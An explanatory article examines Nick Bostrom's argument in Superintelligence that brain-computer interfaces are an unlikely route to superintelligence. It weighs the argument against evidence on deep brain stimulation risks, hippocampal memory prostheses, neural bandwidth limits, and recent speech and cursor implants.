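# Nick Bostrom's assessment of brain-computer interfaces in Superintelligence

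## The proposal to join brains to computers, and Bostrom's verdict

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that carries signals from the brain to a computer, from a computer to the brain, or in both directions. Most work on BCIs aims to help people with paralysis and other disorders of the nervous system. Some scientists and futurists have proposed going further and joining human brains to computers so closely that the pair would think far better than any human does alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, examined that proposal in chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014), on pages 44 to 48. He judged it unlikely to produce superintelligence, his term for an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many very general cognitive domains.

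### How the devices work

Reading from the brain takes several stages. Electrodes pick up electrical activity, and software extracts the features that carry information, such as how fast certain neurons fire. A program called a decoder translates those features into a command, which a device carries out. The user watches the result and adjusts. The 2026 review *Brain–Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Rehabilitation* traces the first such system to 1964, when Grey Walter worked with a surgical patient who had electrodes in the motor cortex, a region that controls movement. The patient used the signals from those electrodes to change the slides on a screen.

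Writing to the brain means stimulating it, usually with electric current. *Neural vs Neuromorphic Interfaces* (2025) gives two established examples. In deep brain stimulation, implanted electrodes send current into a structure deep in the brain, mostly to treat Parkinson's disease. Cochlear implants give people with hearing loss a sense of sound. Some systems work in both directions, so a person can move an artificial hand and feel what it touches.

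*Brain–Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Rehabilitation* quotes a narrower definition from the BCI Society, a professional body. Under this definition, a BCI must measure brain activity and turn it into useful output, while stimulation is optional. A Parkinson's implant that only delivers current would not count. Bostrom discusses that implant under the heading of BCIs, though he remarks that it "does not really communicate with the brain", so his argument requires the wider sense of the term.

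Engineers can read brain activity with or without surgery, and the choice largely determines how much detail they get. The most common non-surgical method is electroencephalography (EEG), which records through electrodes on the scalp (*Consent in flux*, 2026). People can type with EEG by using a speller, which shows letters on a screen and detects the brain's response to the one the user is attending to. Implanted electrodes sit on the surface of the cortex or inside it. According to *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* (2026), arrays that penetrate the cortex resolve details of 10 to 100 micrometers and can record single neurons. They also require surgeons to open the skull, and the signal degrades over time as the immune system reacts. Surface electrodes do less damage and resolve details of millimeters, which is still finer than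 EEG. The debate is mostly about implants because people who hope for a close union of brain and machine want the fine detail.

### The five paths

Bostrom's second chapter asks how anyone might get from present human minds to a superintelligence. His working definition, on page 22, leaves open what the superintelligence is made of. A chess program fails to qualify because it is good only at chess, whereas a human being with an implant would qualify if the combination were good enough. He considers five paths:

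- Artificial intelligence: programmers build a machine that learns, handles uncertainty and forms concepts well enough to have general intelligence.
- Whole brain emulation: scientists scan a human brain in great detail and run a working copy of it as software.
- Biological enhancement: people raise the intelligence of human brains themselves, above all by genetic selection among embryos.
- Brain-computer interfaces: people connect their brains directly to computers and gain the computers' abilities.
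- Networks and organizations: people link many minds with one another and with machines, so that the whole system becomes superintelligent though no single member does.

One form of superintelligence that Bostrom describes in chapter 3, "quality superintelligence", is at least as far above human intelligence as human intelligence is above that of chimpanzees or dolphins. A person with perfect recall and a calculator in the head would be remarkable but would probably still fall well short of that.

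### The people Bostrom answers

Bostrom begins with the case for brain-computer interfaces. An implant might let people use the strengths of digital computers, which he lists as perfect recall, fast and accurate arithmetic, and data transmission at high bandwidth (the amount of information a channel carries per second). The hybrid of brain and computer would then radically outperform an ordinary brain. In endnote 64, he names Kevin Warwick, Stephen Hawking and Ray Kurzweil, who each held some version of this view. Their original statements differ from one another more than the short note suggests.

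Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, made the case in a memoir, *I, Cyborg*, published in Britain in 2002. He believed that machines far more intelligent than humans would eventually make the important decisions, and he wanted to know whether humans could avoid becoming obsolete by upgrading themselves. In a presentation, Warwick (2007) listed the gains he had in mind: better memory, new senses such as infrared and ultrasound, the ability to understand things in more than three dimensions, and "perhaps most importantly" brain-to-brain communication. In a later paper, *Transhumanism* (2016), he described speech as a slow, mechanical medium that lacks power and precision.

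Warwick also experimented on himself. In 1998 a doctor put an identification chip in his upper left arm, and the chip opened doors and switched on lights in his department. On March 14, 2002, according to a University of Reading statement, surgeons in Oxford spent about two hours implanting an array of electrodes on the median nerve in his arm. He used the array to control a robot hand over the internet, between New York and Reading, and felt the force of its grip as nerve stimulation. His wife had electrodes too, and he told Scientific American that his nervous system received one pulse each time she moved her hand.

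These experiments worked, but the electrodes were in an arm, and one pulse per hand movement is far from sharing thoughts. A reviewer of the memoir, in the London Review of Books column *Short Cuts* (2002), doubted that Warwick had shown any need to put machinery inside the body. A disabled person could keep the door-opening chip in a wheelchair, and a telescope already gives superhuman sight. Twelve years later, Bostrom's main complaint about implants was a more general version of this objection.

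Bostrom quotes a few sentences from an interview Hawking gave to the German magazine *Focus*. His source is Paton Walsh (2001), *Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking*, a report for the British newspaper *The Observer*. As the headline suggests, the report presents genetic engineering as Hawking's main recommendation and brain-computer links as a second one. The Associated Press gave the same impression. Both used English wording that had been translated back from German. Angelica (2001), *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, published Hawking's original words, which Kurzweil's website had requested from him, and they put the emphasis on brain-computer links. Hawking wrote that genetic change would help but slowly, because one has to wait about 18 years to see its effect, while computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. He described a direct connection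 to the brain as urgent, so that computers would add to human intelligence instead of opposing it. The correction is credible because the Financial Times reported Hawking making the same contrast in almost the same words in 2014. The back-translation Bostrom quotes preserves the sense of the original, but the original shows Hawking to be a firmer supporter of the cyborg route (the proposal to reach superintelligence by joining brains to computers) than the newspapers did.

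Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, replied to the press version within days. The endnote quotes only his agreement that direct connection is "reasonable, desirable and inevitable". The full reply, Kurzweil (2001), *Response to Stephen Hawking*, rejects genetic engineering as "absurdly slow" and proposes a different kind of connection from Warwick's. Microscopic robots called nanobots would enter the body without surgery, communicate wirelessly with neurons all over the brain, and add many trillions of new connections to the hundred trillion already there. A speaker in the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000) had offered the same machines as an answer to people who would refuse brain surgery. If anyone can build such nanobots, Bostrom's objection about surgical risk does not apply to this version of the proposal, though his other objections still do.

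The rest of Kurzweil's reply is close to Bostrom's own position. Kurzweil expected even the nanobot hybrid to keep pace with AI for only a couple more decades, until around the middle of the century. After that, he wrote, citing the roboticist Hans Moravec, the hybrid brain would be 99.999…% nonbiological and the biological part "pretty trivial". If nearly all the thinking happens in the machine, it is hard to see what the brain adds to its intelligence. This did not trouble Kurzweil, because he regarded such machines as the next step of a civilization that humans began. Bostrom concludes that one might as well build the machine without the brain.

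### The argument in outline

Put in order, Bostrom's reasoning on pages 45 to 47 runs like this:

1. Surgery is risky. Electrodes in the brain can cause infection, bleeding and cognitive decline, and a healthy person would accept those risks only for a very substantial gain.
2. Enhancement is harder than therapy. It is one thing to replace a severed nerve or a deaf ear, and a far more difficult thing to raise the intelligence of a brain that already works.
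3. Eyes, ears, hands and voice already do most of what an implant would do. A healthy person can get most of the benefits from a computer outside the body, which is safer, cheaper and easier to upgrade.
4. The brain's processing limits thought more than its input does. Extra data would help little unless someone also upgraded the machinery that makes sense of it, and that machinery is almost the whole brain. Bostrom calls the required device a "whole brain prosthesis" and equates it with artificial general intelligence.
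5. Thoughts cannot simply be copied between brains. Each brain develops its own way of representing concepts, so there is no common format in which to send them, apart from language.
6. An interface that overcame all this would need AI of human level, since it would have to translate one brain's activity into another's in real time.

*SRG 4*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on the book, reduces the case against BCIs to the health risks, the quality of the brain's existing channels and the likelihood of bottlenecks elsewhere in the brain. It treats copying thoughts as a separate matter. That seems right, because the argument would keep most of its force even if nobody had proposed telepathy.

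The objection about surgery is the one that progress could most easily weaken, since medicine can make operations safer. The comparison with eyes and hands is stronger because it holds even if implants work, as long as a screen and a keyboard are nearly as good. Together with the claim about processing, it implies that a modest interface gives a healthy person little that a telephone does not, while an interface powerful enough to transform human thinking requires human-level AI, which could be run on a computer outside the body. To defeat the argument, a proponent would have to find an implant that makes people much more intelligent and is much easier to build than a human-level AI.

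Bostrom considers two candidates. The first is a memory implant that improved rats' performance on a simple task, which he takes seriously but raises several questions about. The second is the hope that a brain permanently connected to a computer would learn to use the connection unaided, as an infant's brain learns to interpret signals from the eyes. Bostrom replies that, if so, one could show the same information to the eyes and let the brain learn from that (p. 48).

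### How strong the verdict is

Bostrom gives his verdict in one short sentence of the chapter's summary, on page 51, where he writes that BCIs "look unlikely as a source of superintelligence". On page 45 he makes a different claim, that such interfaces are unlikely to be in wide use as enhancements "any time soon". If millions of healthy people bought implants that slightly improved their memory, he would have been wrong about use but could still be right about superintelligence. Medical successes count against neither claim, since he grants that implants can help patients. He also allows, on page 47, that the cyborg route is "not entirely without promise", but there he means promise for cognitive enhancement, a much less demanding goal than superintelligence.

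He chooses not to give a probability or a date for BCIs, though he gives numbers elsewhere. On page 20 he says that a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence not arriving by 2075, or even by 2100, seems too low to him. For genetic enhancement he adds up the delays: five to ten years to gather the data, ten for the practice to spread, and twenty to twenty-five for the children to grow up and start work. The total is 35 to 45 years, so he expects no significant effect on society before mid-century. He makes no such calculation for BCIs, so readers can't check his "unlikely" against a deadline and can only assess his reasons for it.

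The genetic case also shows that Bostrom is not skeptical of human enhancement in general. He writes on page 43 that once the technology is fully developed, new people might be smarter on average than anyone who has yet lived, and he thinks this would probably be enough for "at least weak forms of superintelligence". He considers these forms weak because he holds that machines have vastly greater potential than any biological brain. He also gives networks and organizations some chance of reaching a weak form of collective superintelligence in the long run. BCIs are the only one of the five paths that his summary calls an unlikely source of superintelligence.

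Kurzweil, unlike Bostrom, had ranked implants above genetic change, although both men thought genetic change was slow. Bostrom never compares the two directly to explain his preference, but his claim about processing suggests a reason. Genetic selection alters how the entire brain develops, and evolution has already made humans much more intelligent than other apes this way. An implant adds a connection but leaves the rest of the brain as it was. If human thought is slow mainly because of what happens inside the brain, a better connection would not address the main limit.

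## Surgical risk and the gain that would justify it: the Parkinson's implant and the memory prosthesis

In his objection about surgery, Bostrom weighs the risks of an implant against what a healthy person could gain. The risks he lists on page 45 include infection, bleeding, displaced electrodes and cognitive decline. His evidence on risk comes from the treatment of Parkinson's disease, and his best evidence of a possible gain comes from an experiment on rats.

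### The Parkinson's implant

In Parkinson's disease, cells that supply the brain with dopamine die, and the circuits that control movement stop working properly. Drugs control the symptoms well for some years and less well after that. Surgeons can then offer deep brain stimulation. They pass a thin electrode into the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the movement circuits, usually on both sides of the brain, and connect it to a pulse generator under the skin. Witt, Daniels and colleagues (2008), in *Neuropsychological and psychiatric changes after deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, give the standard setting as 130 pulses a second, each 60 microseconds long, at a voltage that doctors adjust for each patient. The pulses don't depend on what the patient is thinking, which is why Bostrom calls the implant relatively simple. He describes a video of a man who sits slumped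 and motionless until someone switches the current on, then stands up, walks across the room and performs a pirouette.

Even this device has drawbacks. Bostrom cites Smeding, Speelman and colleagues (2006), *Neuropsychological effects of bilateral STN stimulation in Parkinson disease*, which compared patients who had the operation with patients who did not. A later review, *Cognitive Impact of Deep Brain Stimulation on Parkinson's Disease Patients*, reports that the study followed 99 patients who had the operation and 39 who did not for six months. The operated patients did worse on verbal fluency (how many words a person can produce in a minute), selective attention, naming colors and remembering words. They also complained more about their thinking.

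The losses were fairly small. Researchers usually express such differences as an effect size, which is the gap between two groups' average changes divided by the standard deviation of those changes. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The median cognitive effect was −0.3 at six months and −0.5 at twelve months, when Smeding, Speelman and colleagues, in *Predictors of cognitive and psychosocial outcome after STN DBS in Parkinson's Disease*, tested 105 operated patients and 40 controls. They also compared each patient's whole set of results with the control group's, using a method that should wrongly flag about 5% of people, and it flagged 38 of the 105 patients (36%). Some of these patients had not noticed any change, while others had declined severely.

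The group also had the other complications on Bostrom's list, though rarely: two infections of the stimulator, two displaced electrodes and two hemorrhages among 111 people. Still, the patients' movement scores improved by 41%, and 79% of patients reported a better quality of life.

These patients were not randomly assigned to surgery, and the operated group had been ill for about three years longer, so the disease might explain part of the decline. Witt and colleagues randomized 156 patients to surgery or the best available drug treatment, and had full cognitive results for 123 of them after six months. On a 144-point test of general cognition, the surgical group lost 1.2 points more than the drug group, which could easily be chance. Losses on specific tasks were clearer. Operated patients named 4.5 fewer words in a category such as animals, and they took longer to name the ink color of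 a word that spelled a different color. The effect sizes were between −0.4 and −0.5.

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation in the Subthalamic Nucleus on Neurocognitive Function*, pooled six controlled studies, only one of them randomized. Verbal fluency fell by 0.55 and learning and memory by 0.31. They found no significant decline in attention, reasoning or the other abilities they examined. The pooled results therefore support the study Bostrom chose, but the damage is narrower than "cognitive decline" might suggest. Researchers find a loss of verbal fluency most consistently, and *Declining verbal fluency after DBS in Parkinson's disease* (2026) confirms it in 94 more patients.

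Whether the current or the operation causes the loss of verbal fluency matters for BCIs, since many of them record without delivering current. Tröster, Jankovic and colleagues (2016), in *Neuropsychological outcomes from constant current deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, implanted electrodes in 136 patients but waited three months before switching them on in 35. Some of the loss appeared without any stimulation, so inserting the electrodes probably does some of the harm. The current seems to contribute too, because Ricciardi, Cucinotta and colleagues (2025), in *Low/High Multi-Frequency Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus Improves Verbal Fluency*, improved fluency by changing the pattern of pulses, without losing control of movement. Adjusting the pulses after surgery would not undo any damage from inserting the electrodes.

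None of these patients was healthy, so their losses may not predict what a healthy person would lose.

 

Smeding's team found that decline was more likely in patients who were older, had poor attention before surgery or responded weakly to the standard drug. A young person with a healthy brain might therefore lose less. BCI electrodes also tend to sit in or on the surface of the brain, so they cross less tissue than those used for deep brain stimulation. Both carry risks of infection and bleeding. For deep brain stimulation, *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* gives rates of 3–8% for infection, 1–2% for bleeding in the brain and 2–3% for leads that move or break.

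### The safety record of brain-computer interfaces

Few people have had an implanted BCI. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (2026) cites a count of 67 people in 28 long-term trials between 1998 and 2023. Another count, which used different criteria, reached 214 people.

BrainGate, an American research program that places a small array of electrodes in the motor cortex, has some of the longest records. According to *Advancing stroke rehabilitation* (2026), its participants had 5.6 device-related adverse events per 1,000 days over more than 12,000 days with the implant. The rate of serious events was 0.49 per 1,000 days, or about one for every five and a half years with the implant. Skin reactions were the most common problem. The researchers saw no infections inside the skull, no permanent disabilities and no deaths.

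Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 and hopes it will eventually merge people with machines. The company uses a robot to insert flexible threads that carry the electrodes. Its first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, whose experience Vance describes at length in *The Merge*, said that about 85% of the threads had come loose (Popular Science, *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*). Neuralink considered placing threads deeper in later patients, and its *PRIME Study Progress Update* on the second participant describes measures to stop them from retracting. Bostrom lists displaced electrodes among the surgical risks, and in Arbaugh's case they threatened the usefulness of the implant more than his health.

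By November 2026 Neuralink counted more than 30 participants, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved a pivotal trial, which can support an application to sell a device (Silverman, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). Individual operations have gone well. The first British patient went home the day after surgery in October 2025, according to UCLH's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*. Systematic results are harder to find. The company submitted a paper on its first three patients, including safety outcomes, to the New England Journal of Medicine (The Debrief, *Neuralink Submits First Human Clinical Data for Peer Review*). The commentator The Drey Dossier wrote on December 1, 2026 that the paper had still not appeared.

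Results from so few patients cannot establish that an operation is safe enough for healthy people. Suppose 30 people receive an implant and none dies or suffers lasting harm. If the true risk were 10%, the chance of this result would be 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. A risk slightly below 10% would therefore still be compatible with the data at the usual 95% level. A paralyzed person might accept that uncertainty, but few people would accept it for a better memory.

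Some companies are trying to make the surgery less invasive. Synchron's Stentrode is a mesh tube with 16 electrodes that doctors guide through a blood vessel into a large vein beside the motor cortex, so they do not have to open the skull. *Brain-computer interface* (2026) describes this as reducing surgical risk, but the trial it discusses had four patients, too few to measure the size of the reduction. The Stentrode also has far fewer electrodes than the 96 in BrainGate's array, and they sit outside the brain tissue.

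Precision Neuroscience (2025) announced a different approach, in which surgeons slide a thin array onto the brain's surface through a narrow slit in the skull. The company tested the slit in animals, but its first five human patients received the array during standard neurosurgery, so their results provide little evidence about the slit's safety in people. Less invasive devices weaken Bostrom's medical objection, but so far they do so by giving up some of the close contact with neurons that an ambitious interface would need.

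### The memory prosthesis in rats

Bostrom thought the best case for a large gain came from work on the hippocampus, a part of the brain essential for forming new memories. On page 47 he describes how a neural prosthesis (an implant that replaces or assists part of the nervous system) improved the memory of rats. He cites two 2012 papers, one led by Theodore Berger and the other by Robert Hampson.

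The rats had to remember which of two levers they had pressed, left or right, and choose the other one after a delay. Signals in the hippocampus pass from an area called CA3 to one called CA1, and the prosthesis worked alongside that connection:

1. Electrodes recorded from a dozen or two sites in CA3 while the rat did the task, and from a similar number in CA1.
2. A computer learned how firing in CA3 predicted the firing that followed in CA1, and how the patterns for "left" and "right" differed.
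3. The researchers blocked the normal connection, and the rats' memory got worse.
4. The device read the activity in CA3, calculated the pattern that CA1 should have produced, and delivered it to CA1 as electrical pulses. Performance recovered.
5. In rats with a working connection, the device sent an especially clear version of the right pattern. These rats did better than they normally could.

The last step is the important one for Bostrom's question because it improved a healthy brain, though only modestly. A choice between left and right is one bit of information, which the rat's brain had already encoded. The prosthesis strengthened the signal, so the rat forgot less often. It did not give the rat a larger memory or let it solve problems it could not solve before.

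### What the human trials add

Hampson and colleagues tested the method in people in 2018, in *Developing a Hippocampal Neural Prosthetic to Facilitate Human Memory Encoding and Recall*. The participants were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate the source of their seizures. Each patient saw an image and had to pick it out from several others after a delay. The team modeled how CA3 activity predicted CA1 activity in each patient, then stimulated CA1 with the predicted pattern while the patient looked at new images. Short-term memory improved by 37%, and later recognition of the images by 35%.

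A second trial was less encouraging. Roeder and colleagues (2024) worked with 14 epilepsy patients, looking for a fixed pattern of stimulation for each of several categories of image, such as animals or tools. Stimulation made a significant difference in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category, and improvements outnumbered declines by almost two to one. Among patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, the ratio was more than four to one, and nearly all the improvement occurred in this group. These results are promising for treatment but discouraging for enhancement, since people whose memory already worked well gained little.

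Bostrom had asked five questions about the rat experiment, and these trials go only part of the way to answering them:

- Does the method scale to more memories? It has moved from two levers to several categories of image. A pattern for "animal" is still much coarser than a pattern for one particular animal, and people remember many thousands of particular things.
- Can anyone control the combinatorial explosion as the number of neurons grows? If each of 24 neurons either fires or stays silent at a given moment, there are about 17 million possible patterns. With 100 neurons there are about 10<sup>30</sup>. A model avoids learning each pattern separately by finding rules that relate inputs to outputs, and this works for small groups of neurons. Neither human trial shows that it would work for very large ones.
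- Does the improvement have hidden costs? Bostrom suggested that a rat might become worse at generalizing, or at unlearning the association when conditions changed. The human trials did not test for either. The declines that Roeder and colleagues found do show that stimulation can make memory worse.
- Would the subjects benefit if they could use pen and paper? The trials compared memory with and without stimulation, and nobody was allowed notes. For remembering which picture one has seen, a photograph would beat any of the reported gains.
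- How much harder would other parts of the brain be? The hippocampal device exploits a connection that runs mainly in one direction, whereas much of the cortex is full of feedback loops. Success in the human hippocampus leaves this question open.

The question about pen and paper seems to me the hardest for a proponent to answer.

Better models and more electrodes might settle the other four, but a memory implant would still have to compete with cheap external records that do not fade.

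### From therapy to enhancement

When the book came out in 2014, some readers objected that Bostrom drew too sharp a line between therapy and enhancement. They argued that treating patients would pay for the development of smaller electrodes and safer operations, and that some treatments would gradually become enhancements. Drugs for attention disorders, for example, are therapy for some people and an attractive boost for others.

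The objection is sound about risk. The gain a healthy person demands depends on the danger, so if implants became as safe as routine eye surgery, a modest benefit might be enough. Bostrom's requirement of a "very substantial" gain would then no longer apply, and his prediction that enhancement implants will not spread "any time soon" could fail. But safer surgery does not by itself produce the benefit. Therapeutic results are also weaker evidence about enhancement than the objection assumes, because a device can restore a weak memory without improving a strong one, as the 2024 trial suggests.

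As of late 2026, the gradual shift has not visibly begun. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists studies for people with paralysis, severe speech impairment or severe vision impairment, but none for healthy volunteers. The company's pivotal trial is also for patients, and its implant remains experimental. There appears to be no well-documented case of a healthy person receiving a brain implant to become more intelligent, although a private operation could have escaped notice.

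The nearest known case is Phil Kennedy, an American neurologist who had pioneered implants for people unable to speak. In 2014 he paid a surgeon in Belize to put electrodes into his own healthy brain. His aim was research rather than enhancement, as he wanted recordings from someone who could still talk, to help him build a speech decoder. He temporarily lost the ability to speak after the operation, and surgeons later had to remove most of the hardware.

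## Whether bandwidth limits human thought: the retina and the speech implant

Even if surgery became perfectly safe, an implant would still have to offer a healthy person something that a screen and keyboard don't. The benefit usually suggested is speed, because people read, type and talk slowly compared with computers, and a direct connection might remove that bottleneck. Bostrom responds separately on input to the brain and output from it, and his case is much stronger on input.

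### How much the eye can carry

On page 45 Bostrom writes that the human retina can transmit nearly 10 million bits per second, a bit being the information in one yes-or-no answer. The figure comes from Koch and colleagues (2006), *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*. They showed moving natural scenes to guinea pig retinas and recorded from the ganglion cells, whose fibers form the optic nerve. Variation between repeats of the same scene counts as noise, so a cell's firing carries a lot of information if it differs between scenes but stays almost identical when a scene is repeated. The cells averaged roughly 10 bits per second each. A human retina has about a million ganglion cells, which gives about 10 million bits per second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compares this rate to an Ethernet connection.

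This rough estimate assumes that human cells resemble guinea pig cells and that no two cells send the same information. The rate per cell also depends on the experiment. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* cites rates of 13 or 21 bits per second for guinea pig cells, depending on their type, and only 2 or 3 for rabbit cells when the stimulus was a flashing spot.

Bostrom's argument would still hold if the retina figure were much too high. Someone who reads 250 words a minute, at about six characters a word, takes in 25 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so reading delivers roughly 25 bits per second. The eye could carry 400,000 times as much, or 40,000 times as much if the retina figure were ten times too high.

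### Ten bits per second

Bostrom explains the unused capacity by saying that people are limited by how quickly the brain can make sense of data (p. 46), but he gives no measurement of that speed. Ten years later, Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) collected such measurements in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* and estimated that human behavior runs at about 10 bits per second, whatever the task.

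They count the different actions a person could have chosen in a given time, ignoring variations that don't matter, such as how hard a typist strikes a key. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. At one bit per character, that is 10 bits per second. Their other results range from about 5 bits per second for memorizing binary digits to 39 for speech and up to 50 for recognizing objects, so "10" is an order-of-magnitude estimate.

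The most useful example for Bostrom's claim is blindfolded speedcubing, because it separates taking information in from acting on it. The player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. The player's eyes could have delivered those 65 bits in a tiny fraction of a second, so a faster input connection would have saved almost none of that time.

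Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object in a published comment, summarized in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thinking but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they say engages most neurons in the central nervous system. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of the implant company Paradromics calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, assuming 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, updated ten times a second. The objection matters a great deal to someone designing a robotic arm, but it does little to weaken Bostrom's argument, which is about intelligence.

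Angle, who sells brain implants, concedes that people make decisions slowly. He says a 100-bit-per-second telephone modem from 1959 could transmit everything a person wants to do. He defends high-capacity implants on two other grounds. An implant has to record a great deal of neural activity to find the few bits that matter, much as a speed camera needs a sharp photograph to read a short license plate. And people want to see and move, which is a richer experience than receiving a verbal summary and giving orders. Both are reasons to build better implants for patients, but they give no reason to expect the implants to make anyone think faster.

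Bits per second, however, measure only how fast people make choices, not how good the choices are or how much work went into each. A great physicist and a mediocre one may type at the same speed. So the evidence supports Bostrom's claim that extra input would do little, but it leaves open whether a device could improve the processing itself.

### The whole brain prosthesis

Bostrom thinks that improving the processing would mean upgrading almost all of the brain with a "whole brain prosthesis," which would take human-level AI.

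The weak step in Bostrom's argument is the move from upgrading part of the brain to upgrading nearly all of it. Partial prostheses might help long before anyone could build a complete one, just as a calculator is useful even though it only does arithmetic. Bostrom partly concedes this by accepting that the hippocampal implant improved memory in healthy rats.

Speeding up one part of a task saves at most the time that part takes, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose recalling facts takes up a fifth of the time someone spends on a problem. An implant that made recall instantaneous would let the person work 1.25 times as fast. To work ten times as fast, the person would have to eliminate 90% of the time, which means speeding up almost every mental process involved. This supports Bostrom's position on superintelligence, but a partial prosthesis could still be a worthwhile enhancement.

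The calculation covers only speed, and a partial prosthesis might also let people do things they otherwise couldn't. Working memory is probably the best candidate. People can hold only a few items in mind at once, and written notes don't fully make up for this because people still have to combine the items in their heads. Zheng and Meister point out that even chess grandmasters consider moves one at a time. An implant that let someone follow a hundred lines of play at once would be a real gain in intelligence that no screen could provide. But it would have to change how the brain thinks, which a faster connection wouldn't do. The human memory trials, which helped patients recognize pictures, are far from achieving this.

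### Letting the brain learn the connection

Bostrom replies that if the brain could learn to use an implant unaided, it could learn equally well from the same signals sent to the eyes or ears (p. 48). In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita's team converted camera images into vibrations against the backs of blind volunteers, who learned to recognize objects from the vibrations. Their success with this technique, called sensory substitution, suggests that the brain can learn a new code through a healthy sense, without an implant.

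Zheng and Meister make the same suggestion even for patients. They note that despite decades of work on retinal implants, the recipients all remained legally blind, and they propose that a computer describe the scene aloud instead. Their verdict on the implants now looks too harsh. In a trial that Holz and colleagues reported in 2025, a newer implant called PRIMA meaningfully improved visual acuity in 26 of 32 patients with advanced macular degeneration. But this was a therapeutic success in people whose own retinas had failed, and a person with working eyes already has better vision than PRIMA provides.

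The eye has drawbacks as a substitute for an implant. People see fine detail only near the center of their gaze, and someone who is driving can't also watch a stream of symbols. An implant could leave the eyes free, but it would still compete for attention, which seems to be the scarce resource. Zheng and Meister ask why people at a party can follow only one conversation, although their ears pick up all of them.

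### What speech implants can do

Bostrom begins his discussion of output with the devices of his time, which let patients spell out a few words a minute. He imagines a better implant that picks up inner speech from Broca's area, a region of the frontal lobe involved in producing language. He argues that healthy people wouldn't want it, because a microphone with speech recognition does the same job (p. 46).

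The technology has improved enormously since then. A modern speech implant records from neurons while a paralyzed person tries to talk. The decoder turns the activity into phonemes, the sound units of words, and a language model assembles these into likely sentences. According to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts*, the first such decoder to work in a person with speech paralysis appeared in 2021 with a vocabulary of 50 words. Later systems compare as follows, with ordinary talking and typing for scale:

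| | Words a minute | Words wrong | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% | 125,000 |
| UC San Francisco, 2023 | 78 | 25.5% | 1,024 |
| UC Davis, 2024 | 31.6 | 2.5% | 125,000 |
| Neuralink, October 2026 | 75 | 5.8% | 125,000 |
| Advanced typist | 120 | | |
| Comfortable narration | 160 | | |

江流川 (2026) gives the speeds of the two 2023 systems in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*. Card and colleagues (2024) report both systems' error rates in the paper that introduced the UC Davis system. *A Lost Voice Regained* gives the UC Davis system's average speed. The typing and narration speeds are from Zheng and Meister.

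Neuralink's result is the least certain because it comes from one participant's first week of use, and the company hasn't explained what kind of test it used, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026). This matters because reading set sentences aloud is easier than conversation. The evidence from UC Davis is much more substantial. Its participant, Casey Harrell, who has the paralyzing disease ALS, used the implant at home for 19 months and more than 3,800 hours, producing over 180,000 sentences. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he works full time with it.

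Broca's area was a poor guess. The Stanford team placed some of its electrodes there and found almost no usable information about the words its participant was trying to say. The useful signals came from the motor cortex and nearby areas that control the lips, tongue and jaw. The UC Davis team put its electrodes in the same region, the left precentral gyrus. The decoders mostly read attempted speech movements, a stage closer to the muscles than Bostrom had in mind.

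Bostrom was more accurate about inner speech. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz and colleagues (2025) decoded sentences that participants only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy. Their decoder also picked up some of the numbers that participants counted silently, although nobody had asked them to use inner speech. This supports Bostrom's worry about an "intracranial listening device", but the team also showed ways to prevent unintended decoding, such as requiring the user to think a password first. In *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding*, Zhang and colleagues have since trained a decoder with aligned representations of attempted and imagined speech, so that learning from one helps it decode the other.

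The comparison with a microphone has held up well. David Brandman, who co-led the UC Davis work, told Yehya in 2024 that its 97% accuracy was better than that of many smartphone voice apps. The implant can now match the microphone on accuracy, but it would be slower for a healthy person, since people talk about twice as fast as the quickest decoders. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives Neuralink's goal as 140 words a minute, which would roughly equal ordinary speech. The implant's only advantage would then be silent dictation, which would be useful in public, but few people would have brain surgery to get it.

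Cursor control has come closer to what healthy people can do. Researchers measure it by having the user select one target after another on a grid of squares. On a 30-by-30 grid, each correct choice picks out one square in 900, which conveys nearly 10 bits. In 2017 the best user in a Stanford study reached 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. In October 2026 Neuralink announced a rate of 11.32 bits per second. According to Jin (2026), in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей*, the company says this is higher than most people without motor impairments achieve.

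The same announcement described an AI model trained on recordings from more than 50,000 hours of implant use. The model kept decoders working for weeks instead of days, and some participants now calibrate for ten minutes a week instead of ten minutes a day. Neuralink also demonstrated a cursor that jumps straight to the intended target. But ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* lists 17.1 as the best score at Neuralink, on a slightly larger grid, so the implant has not yet beaten the best known score on this kind of test.

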